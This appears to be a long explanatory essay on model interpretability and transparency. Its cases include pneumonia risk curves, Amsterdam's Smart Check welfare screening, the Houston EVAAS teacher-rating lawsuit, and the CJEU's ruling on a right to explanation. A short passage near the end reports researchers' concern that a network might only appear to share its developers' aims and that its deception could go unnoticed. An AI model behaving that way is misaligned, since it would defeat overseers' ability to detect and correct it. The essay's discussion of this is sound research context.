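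The second model in the paper was much larger. It predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using 3,956 input variables and records of 195,901 patients. Its AUC was 0.783, nearly the same as LogitBoost's. With 4,456 terms, the model is not practically simulatable, and even reading each curve once would take days. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much each added to one patient's score. For one high-risk patient, the largest contributions came from 40 hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. For another, they came from a group of cancer drugs and steroids. This method is useful for explaining a single prediction, but a harmful curve that affects only a few patients could easily go unnoticed.

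### How a readable curve can mislead

The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate shows high risk at very low and very high rates and hardly any change between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The dataset contains no patients with a recorded rate in that range, apparently because hospital staff considered those rates normal and entered them as zero, as they did for 91% of patients. The curve displays exactly what the model computes, but a doctor reading it might conclude, with no data to support the conclusion, that differences between 40 and 120 do not matter.

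In the age curve, risk rises mostly smoothly but jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the first jump reflects retirement, which might change people's insurance and how soon they see a doctor, and whether the second occurs because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They could not rule out chance. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human or social causes or from policy.

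He also points out that whether a model is correct depends on its use. The unrepaired pneumonia model suits a health insurer, because asthmatics who receive the usual care do die less often. A hospital deciding whom to treat has to repair it first. The asthma curve is the same in both cases, so a person can't tell whether it needs changing without also knowing how the hospital treats asthmatics and what it will use the score for.

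A part can also change its meaning when the rest of the model changes. Lipton warned that the link between vaccination and flu risk might come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age. Suppose that old people catch flu more often and are more likely to have had the vaccine:

| | Vaccinated people with flu | Unvaccinated people with flu |
|---|---|---|
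| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Young | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) |

These numbers are invented. Vaccination lowers the risk in both age groups, yet vaccinated people as a whole get flu more often because most of them are old. A logistic regression that uses only vaccination would give it a weight of about +0.6, so anyone reading the weight would think the vaccine harmful. If age is added to the model, the weight on vaccination falls to between −0.7 and −0.5. Both models are simple, and both weights correctly describe what their model does, but the first weight reflects who tends to get flu rather than what the vaccine does.

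Caruana and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own curves, some of which would change if they added or removed inputs and retrained the model. The asthma problem is harder to fix than the vaccination example, where age is easy to record. Learning how asthmatics fare without intensive care would mean withholding it from some of them.

Professionals make mistakes with these graphs too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), including Caruana, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. They studied two tools: a package that fits additive models, and SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found similar problems among lay people who could see a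 model's coefficients, so statistical training does not seem to be enough to prevent them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried an additive model on a more political decision, which welfare applications to investigate. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. It was supposed to flag fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged.

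Dutch officials had reason to be careful because an algorithm for detecting childcare benefits fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts how Amsterdam consulted academics, tested for bias and chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones.

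The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and several versions of the model through a public records request. Its account of the methods, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies Smart Check as an explainable boosting machine with 15 input variables. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, confirms the number of inputs but does not name the type of model. It says the data covered applicants' home address, housing situation, income, assets and any earlier benefits. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw that the Pulitzer Center republished, gives the number of addresses on file as one example of an input.

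The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for ethnic background. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often than another, the model could have learned to wrongly flag that group more often too.

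### The bias tests

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch citizens more often than others.

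These results depend on how one measures a wrong flag. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

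The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

A little arithmetic shows why no adjustment could have equalised all four. The third measure equals

(share flagged × share of flags that are wrong) / (share with nothing to investigate)

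The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model flagged both groups equally often and was wrong about the same share of flags, it would wrongly flag the same percentage of each group. Because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants were innocent, each innocent non-Dutch applicant would still be more likely to be flagged. Lighthouse Reports goes further and writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That doesn't follow, since two measures can improve together. But the measures can't all be equal across both groups while the groups differ in this way and the model flags some people wrongly.

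The readable curves helped less here than they had with asthma, which had its own term that the researchers could see and delete. Smart Check had no term for nationality, so any information about nationality had to come through other inputs, such as housing or earlier benefits, each of which could look reasonable alone. The city found the bias by comparing results across groups. This test would have worked just as well on a black box, and it required people's nationalities even though the model did not use them.

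To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data and retrained the model. Among applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among applicants who had not merited investigation, it did the reverse. Inputs that had been proxies for nationality should then predict errors less strongly.

On the earlier applications, reweighting nearly removed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationalities, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse after reweighting, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be balanced for migrants overall and still treat migrant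 women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

### The pilot and its end

In mid-2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely than other applicants.

Nobody has satisfactorily explained the reversal. The groups must have been fairly small, so chance may account for some of it. The applicants also differed from the training cases. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the model flagged too many people because the city set the cut-off score, 0.56, too low for a population in which far fewer applications deserved investigation. Raising the cut-off could have fixed that, but would not necessarily have corrected the imbalance between groups.

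Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, though the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports explains that the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications because Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. The newsroom's figures also have a weakness, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. City staff ran the reporters' tests and returned totals, and when they reran parts of the city's own analysis, the results differed slightly from the originals.

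In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. Some staff had wanted another year to improve it. The city council backed his decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

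Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this choice was also a decision and that it left the existing bias in place.

### Whether to screen at all

The people most likely to face an investigation had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, heard about the plan in late 2021. The city's team explained the model's purpose, data, inputs and bias analysis, and answered questions.

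In March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. It objected to the use of year of birth as discriminatory, and the city removed age and several other inputs. The readable design probably helped, since lay people could consider each input separately and say which ones they found unacceptable.

The council's other objections did not depend on the details of the model. It estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it thought that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the city using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, made a similar complaint. She learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had worked on it for years.

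No set of curves could have resolved these objections. Curves can show how many points an applicant receives for having several addresses, but not whether a city should use that fact to decide whose home to inspect, or how many needless investigations are acceptable to catch one incorrect claim. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, also criticized the existing system of caseworkers, which she said the council had always considered discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the distrust that welfare recipients face. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

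## Algorithmic transparency in a dispute over teacher ratings

The phrase "algorithmic transparency" has two largely unrelated meanings. Lipton's sense concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, training provably converges on a single answer, even on data nobody has collected yet, which is some reassurance to an organisation that keeps retraining its model on new cases. In policy, the phrase usually means disclosure. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes transparency in AI as, broadly, how far the people concerned can see and understand a system's design, development and deployment.

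A lawsuit in Houston, Texas, concerned a teacher-rating system that used well-understood mathematics, but about which almost nothing was disclosed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly on their students' test results in 2011–12. These results made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% by 2014–15. Where it could, the district used scores from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), licensed from the software company SAS. In 2012 it made low scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years it removed 20% to 25% of them each year.

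### What EVAAS estimates

A value-added model tries to estimate how much a teacher contributed to students' progress on standardised tests. EVAAS comes in several versions. For tests that students take in consecutive grades, an undated white paper by SAS gives a model that amounts to

test score = average for the subject, grade and year + effects of current and earlier teachers + unexplained remainder

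A fifth-grader's mathematics score therefore depends partly on her third- and fourth-grade teachers. If two teachers share a class, the model weights their effects by each one's share of the teaching. It normally leaves out family background because SAS reasons that a student's earlier scores already reflect any lasting influence from it.

The model treats every teacher as average until there is enough evidence to the contrary. Ignoring earlier teachers, suppose that a teacher's n students score d points above expectation on average. Her estimated effect is then

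effect = d × nθ / (1 + nθ)

where θ compares two variances: how much teachers differ from one another, and how much students of the same teacher differ. With an invented θ of 0.04, a teacher whose 25 students average 4 points above expectation gets an effect of 2 points. With only five such students, she would get about 0.7.

Houston based its ratings on an index, the effect divided by its standard error, which measures the effect's uncertainty. An index from 1 up to 2 meant "above" average, 2 or more meant "well above", and anything from −1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference". If the standard deviation is 2 points among teachers and 10 among students, the teacher with 25 students has an index of about 1.4 and rates "above". The teacher with five has an index of about 0.4 and rates "no detectable difference", although her students did just as well. Jesse Rothstein, a Berkeley economist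 and expert witness for the teachers, found that Houston teachers with few students overwhelmingly landed in the middle category. VAMboozled!'s *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses’ Findings about the EVAAS*, by the teachers' other expert, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, quotes this finding.

### Whether the model has one solution

If the variances are known, the teacher effects come from a set of linear equations that, according to the white paper, has a unique solution. That step is algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense. But nobody knows the variances in advance, so software has to estimate them too, usually by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable, a method called maximising the likelihood.

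Gross, Drton and Petrović (2011) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Degree of Variance Component Models* that general-purpose software does not guarantee that it has found the values that maximize the likelihood, because the likelihood can have several peaks and a program may stop at a lower one. They studied a simple model with one set of groups. In a school, each group would be one teacher's students. If every group is the same size, finding the peak takes only linear equations. If all q groups differ in size, the equations have 3q − 3 solutions, though many may be negative or complex numbers, which can't be variances.

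In one example, Gross and colleagues used the yields of 30 preparations of dyestuff from six batches. When they removed three measurements to make the batches unequal, θ became the root of a seventh-degree polynomial. Its coefficients change sign only once, so it has exactly one positive root, which proves that the likelihood has a single peak. They also found datasets for which the likelihood has two peaks. *On the maximum likelihood degree of linear mixed models* (2016) likewise notes that several peaks are possible in this family of models, which includes EVAAS.

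A wrong peak could change ratings. In the invented example, if the software underestimated how much teachers differ and settled on θ = 0.01, the effect for the teacher with 25 students would shrink from 2 points to 0.8. Her index would be about 0.9, so her rating would fall from "above" to "no detectable difference".

EVAAS therefore lacks a general proof that its whole fitting procedure reaches a single best answer, but mathematicians know far more about that procedure than about training a neural network. Lipton wrote that nobody understood why the procedures for training deep networks work so well, or could guarantee beforehand that they would work on a new problem.

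### What the teachers could not recompute

SAS treated its software and algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them from both the teachers and the district. Teachers received a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to them. The district admitted that teachers could not recompute their own scores from this information. It did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to do so.

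Rothstein had much better access. After months of negotiation, SAS let him read its program code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco. He still could not reproduce the scores, and he said the information the district had given him about the model was far from sufficient.

Besides the equations, a teacher would have needed the code, the rules for cleaning the data, and the test scores of everyone in the comparison to recompute a rating. SAS (2024) sets out the equations and cleaning rules for a different EVAAS model, which Texas uses to check districts' own teacher ratings. That model leaves out students who have too few earlier test scores, usually fewer than three. It also discards scores that are badly out of line with a student's other results, and it discards suspiciously low scores more readily than suspiciously high ones. Houston's teachers could have learned a good deal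 from such a document, but they still could not have recomputed a rating without the other students' scores.

Each rating is calculated from averages and variances that depend on everyone's scores. The district told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's report without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility". Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable when a model compares teachers with one another. One correction would usually change the other scores only slightly, but a slight change could matter a great deal near a cut-off. A teacher whose index fell from −1.99 to −2.01 would move from "below" average to "well below", and into the group that the district wanted to remove.

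Houston's teachers could not object to particular inputs as effectively as Amsterdam's benefit recipients did with Smart Check. The opposite combination occurs when a developer releases a neural network's parameters. Anyone can download them, but no one can prove that training reached a unique solution.

### The ruling and the settlement

The teachers' union and a group of teachers sued the district in 2014. The district asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial, and in May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith did so on every claim except procedural due process.

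Under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, a state cannot take a person's property without due process of law, and a teacher's right to her job under a contract counts as property. A school district that wants to dismiss her must give its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court decided that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for retesting, and the Texas court applied the same reasoning to EVAAS scores.

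The district argued that a score was only one factor in a dismissal. The judge found this hard to believe, given the district's targets for removing low-scoring teachers. The district also argued that the Constitution did not require trade secrets to be made public. The judge agreed, but concluded that the remedy was to overturn the policy without disclosing the trade secrets.

In this part of the ruling, "accuracy" meant only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching, because the law required only a rational connection between the scores and the district's aim of employing effective teachers. Rothstein himself had agreed there was pretty good evidence that a teacher's EVAAS score correlated with her effect on test results. The judge also rejected claims that the system was unconstitutionally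 vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

The due process claim never reached trial. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district agreed in October 2017 to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of "unverifiable" scores. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the American Federation of Teachers' press release *Federal Suit Settlement*, the restriction applies as long as teachers cannot independently test or challenge their scores. The district also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals. SAS did not have to disclose anything further.

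### Equally accurate models that disagree

The teachers needed disclosure, but the training procedure can also matter to fairness. Suppose a bank trains a neural network twice on the same loan records. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so the two networks will differ. They may be equally accurate overall but make different predictions for the same applicant, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Whether that applicant gets a loan then depends on which network the bank keeps. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports predictive multiplicity in medical AI, where small variations in training changed the predictions for individual patients without significantly changing overall performance.

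*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example that doesn't depend on randomness. In it, 100 people are sorted into four groups of 25 by two yes-or-no facts. The outcome is positive for everyone with exactly one "yes" and negative for everyone else. A simple linear model can get any three groups right but never all four, so four models tie for best, each right about 75 people. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which model the analyst picks.

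Marx and colleagues measured the same thing in ProPublica's COMPAS records. They found that 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one linear model that was at most 1% less accurate than the best one. Switching to a single competing model could change the predictions for more than 17%. These are worst cases, because they used optimisation to find the models that disagreed most. Ordinary retraining might produce much less disagreement.

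Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no outcome only when one of them is wrong, so the share of cases they disagree on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If each misclassifies a third of people, they could disagree about up to two thirds. Rudin hopes to find simple models for noisy problems because these problems have large Rashomon sets, but their high error rates also leave the most room for arbitrary predictions.

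The problem may be milder in practice. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models of reoffending could agree much more often than in the theoretical worst case. They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these models assigns. This resolves disagreements in the prisoner's favour, though a court worried about public safety might object.

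Multiplicity can affect groups as well as individuals. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work by Ganesh and colleagues in which randomness in training caused measures of group fairness to vary substantially between runs. An auditor who tests one trained model may therefore reach a conclusion that would not hold if the model were retrained.

Ordinary logistic regression has a unique solution, so refitting it to the same data gives the same model, and no applicant loses a loan because of a random starting point. But the analyst still chose the method and the input variables, and other reasonable choices could have changed the decision. The competing models that Marx and colleagues found were also linear. Rothstein used the Houston district's data to build a different value-added model and got quite different scores and rankings.

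How much arbitrary differences between models matter also depends on how people use the predictions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), on college admissions, notes a lack of evidence on whether these differences carry over into final decisions. They probably would have in Houston, where the district set targets for removing teachers with low scores.

### What training leaves open

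Alignment researchers have a related concern. Barez and colleagues point out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so two networks might do equally well in training and in every test even if one shares its developers' aims and the other only appears to.

In the loan example, the bank could train several networks and count the applicants for whom their predictions differ. This is harder with a large language model, partly because training one is expensive, but mainly because the differences that alignment researchers fear may appear only in situations nobody has thought to test. Proving that training reaches a unique solution would not remove the fear, since that solution could be a network with the wrong aims.

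Barez and colleagues use "interpretability gap" to mean the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow, and that deceptive behaviour could then go unnoticed and safety guarantees could fail unexpectedly. Some researchers study networks during training as well as afterwards, hoping to forecast their behaviour or to intervene before an unwanted mechanism forms.

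### Disclosure without accountability

Ananny and Crawford argued in 2018 that people may be able to see a system and still be unable to hold anyone to account for it. As Smith and colleagues summarise the argument, disclosure can even help powerful organisations keep their position by overwhelming people with documents that look transparent but that few can find or understand. Rothstein could see the EVAAS code but still could not check a score. The settlement protected Houston's teachers from dismissal over unverifiable scores, although it did not show them any code.

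AI developers have recently been disclosing less. Smith and colleagues cite a Stanford index that has scored the developers of large AI models on 100 indicators since 2023. The average score fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025. Companies reveal especially little about their training data, and many do not even state the size or design of their models. They may be protecting trade secrets or avoiding copyright claims, and some argue that secrecy makes their systems safer.

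Smith and colleagues also surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or products that use it, and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

The survey asked about 13 kinds of transparency, such as source citations, privacy policies, independent audits and ways to seek redress. None concerned the mathematical properties of training. Users, builders and policymakers gave the 13 similar average importance ratings, from 82 to 84 out of 100. But users said that only 47% were available in the tools they used, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers.

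These figures reflect what people know about as well as what companies provide. Only 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its risks, compared with 73% of builders. Many people could not say whether some items existed, and the availability figures leave those answers out. Most users and builders came from an online research platform and most policymakers through personal contacts, so the sample was not random.

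The information people wanted also depended on the task. When users imagined a routine, low-stakes request, 12% put information about what the system should not be used for among their three most useful items, compared with 44% when they imagined asking about their health.

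## User-facing explanation after a refused phone contract

A user-facing explanation is an account addressed to someone who uses a system or is affected by its decision. The Houston teachers needed enough information to check a calculation, but many people who lose out through an automated decision want something more modest, such as a few plain sentences about why it went against them and what would have changed it. Some people in the European Union now have a legal right to a user-facing explanation, and the leading case on that right began when someone was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month.

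### The credit agency's answer

An Austrian mobile operator refused to give or extend a contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, recounts the dispute that followed.

CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets a person ask an organisation that makes automated decisions about her for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect someone. Where the law permits such decisions, the person can usually state her view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The operator had refused the contract, but the agency still had duties towards CK, because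 the CJEU had ruled in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK the information. She already had a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything else. In October 2019 a federal court decided that the score and statement were not enough for her to understand how the score was produced. The agency then disclosed nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declared itself satisfied.

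CK then challenged the council's decision in Vienna's administrative court. The court asked an expert what the agency owed her, and the expert's list was long:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received on each factor
- the ranges within which the agency treated different data alike

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after her own.

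The Vienna court had good reason to want the explanation checked. The information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment used for the phone contract implied that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it may have described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal, in which case it would not have helped her understand the decision.

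In February 2022 the court referred questions to the CJEU, asking what makes information "meaningful" and whether CK had to receive enough to contest the decision effectively. It also asked whether she must be able to verify what the agency told her, and what should happen if verification would reveal other people's data or a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the court asked whether EU law allowed that.

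### What the CJEU required

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which does not bind courts in the way the articles do. In February 2025 the CJEU settled the matter for automated decisions, ruling that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced.

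The judges compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions are closer to "useful", the Romanian is closer to "relevant", and the English and German can suggest that the information is easy to understand. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They also considered the purpose of the right and reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision before they understand the reasons for it.

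The agency therefore has to explain to CK, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, even if they are complex. She has to be able to understand which of her data it used. Sending her only a complex mathematical formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not meet this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

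Two items on the expert's list, the formula and the value for each factor, would have helped CK recompute her score. The CJEU made clear that a person who has the whole calculation may still not have received an explanation. It did not forbid the agency to provide the two items, and it did not address formulas simple enough for anyone to follow.

The CJEU then suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, in which the agency would tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. The CJEU offered this as one possibility and left the choice to the Vienna court.

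The court was less definite about verification. Another part of Article 15 allows CK to check that the personal data the agency holds about her are correct. If there were two assessments, she can also see the one made for the operator, and the agency has to explain why its result differed from that of the equally weighted assessment. The judges did not require that she be able to recompute her score. The Houston judge, by contrast, thought a description of the method was no substitute for being able to check how SAS had applied it.

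An agency can no longer refuse outright by citing trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Austrian rule broke EU law because it settled in advance that secrecy would normally prevail. This gives CK some protection, because someone other than the agency can compare the explanation with the actual calculation. It is less certain that an authority would find an error, since Rothstein read the EVAAS code for the Houston teachers and still could not reproduce their scores.

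### Counterfactual explanations of a small score

An invented score shows what the CJEU's suggestion involves. Suppose an agency calculates

S = 50 + 0.5 × (income in thousands of euros) − 8 × (late payments) − 6 × (recent moves)

and a phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant earns €40,000, has made one late payment and has moved twice recently. Her score is 50 + 20 − 8 − 12 = 50, so the company refuses her. Here are some changes that might have helped:

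| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 58 | Refused |
| No recent moves | 62 | Accepted |
| Income of €60,000 | 60 | Accepted |
| No late payment and one move instead of two | 64 | Accepted |
| No late payment and an income of €44,000 | 60 | Accepted |

Each of the last four rows is a correct counterfactual explanation. Programs that produce such explanations usually look for the smallest change that reverses the decision, but somebody has to decide how to compare a house move with a pay rise. If one move counts as much as €1,000, two fewer moves is a much smaller change than earning another €20,000, but if it counts as much as €15,000, the pay rise is the smaller change.

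The smallest change may also be useless to her. She can't undo a move, though she can wait until it no longer counts as recent. If the late payment is an error in the records, she would want to know that correcting it will not be enough. A company that reports only the changes that would reverse the refusal would not tell her this.

A counterfactual explanation also assumes that everything else stays the same. Suppose she finds a job that pays €60,000 but has to move again to take it. Her score becomes 50 + 30 − 8 − 18 = 54, and the company refuses her again, although it told her truthfully that an income of €60,000 would have been enough.

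### Attribution scores

Other programs report how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. On the invented score, which is already linear, LIME would roughly recover the coefficients 0.5, −8 and −6. On a more complicated model, the coefficients describe only how the model treats applicants similar to her, and they depend on how broadly the analyst defines "similar".

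SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a reference applicant, replaces her values with the real applicant's one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. The order can matter, so SHAP averages these changes over all possible orders. For example, suppose a model deducts 10 points from people who have both a late payment and a recent move. If the real applicant has both and the reference applicant has neither, the whole deduction occurs when the second of the two is added. Averaging over both orders gives each of them −5.

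The invented score has no such combinations, so the order makes no difference and the result is simply

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

The result still depends on the reference applicant. The table below compares the same refused applicant with two others. One of them has half a late payment because a reference is often an average over many people.

| | Reference with a score of 65 | Reference with a score of 43 |
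|---|---|---|
| Income, late payments, moves | 50, 0.5, 1 | 30, 2, 1 |
| Contribution of income | −5 | +5 |
| Contribution of late payments | −4 | +8 |
| Contribution of moves | −6 | −6 |
| Total difference | −15 | +7 |

Her income of €40,000 counts against her when the program compares her with someone who earns €50,000, and in her favour when it compares her with someone who earns €30,000. Both calculations are correct, so a company that wanted to avoid an argument about income could compare her with the lower earner and truthfully report that her income had helped her.

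The explanation depends on a choice that the formula does not determine, even though the model is fully visible and simulatable and each part has an obvious meaning.

### Explanations from an opponent

That freedom of choice is central to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022). When a company debugs its own model, or works with doctors on software that detects skin cancer, everyone wants the most helpful explanation. The paper calls such situations cooperative. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the applicant may want to use the explanation to contest the decision, while the bank would prefer an explanation that gives her no grounds to do so.

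A false explanation is little help to someone who wants to contest a decision or do better next time. But Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. An explanation program can report how close someone is to the cut-off, how the prediction responds to small changes, or how the person compares with others, and all of these may be accurate. The company chooses the program, its settings, the reference data and the model, and outsiders would find it hard to show that any one of those choices was wrong.

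Their experiments show how much the choices can matter. When they applied four explanation programs to a single prediction by one model, the programs gave different results for which input variable had contributed most. On a German credit dataset with 20 input variables, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical person who received the same prediction from two models, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for the other.

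In an invented dataset with two groups (say, men and women), changing the reference data from one group to both moved almost all of the attribution from one input variable to the other. The most worrying result came from breast cancer data, where the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. A recipient could not have known from the explanation whether the model had learned anything.

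Companies can also manipulate explanations of this kind to hide a model's use of a protected attribute such as race or sex.

A regulator might try to check the explanations, but she would at least need to run the model on cases she chose. Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then ignore the explanations and test the decisions themselves, for example by comparing the model's errors across groups. Amsterdam discovered the bias in Smart Check this way. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if people are unwilling to trust the company with so much discretion, the only solution is to forbid the black box and use a simpler model, which is close to Rudin's position on COMPAS.

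They expected explanations of simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on the question. The invented score only partly supports this expectation. If the agency publishes the weights, anyone can redo the comparison with a different reference applicant and notice that income can count either for or against the applicant. If the agency keeps the weights secret, the applicant gains nothing from the model's simplicity.

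The experiments show that a company could choose a convenient explanation, but not how often companies do. Some disagreement between the programs is unsurprising because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues accept this but argue that the company still decides which of those things to report. Their advice to test the model directly is more useful to a regulator than to CK, who had one decision to contest and no access to the model.

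*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), by Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter, had proposed a different approach that answers part of this objection. Drawing on philosophy and the social sciences, the paper argued that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A good explanation should therefore be contrastive. It should also be open to dispute, as in a conversation where the listener can question an answer and ask for another.

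For the invented score, this would let the applicant ask why the company refused her but accepted, say, her colleague with the same salary. Because she would choose the reference, the company could not pick a poorer applicant to make her income look like an advantage. She would still have to trust the numbers in the answer, but counterfactual explanations can give her some way to test them. If the company tells her that she would pass without the recent moves, and then refuses her again after they have dropped off her record, either the statement was false or something else has changed, and she can demand to know which.

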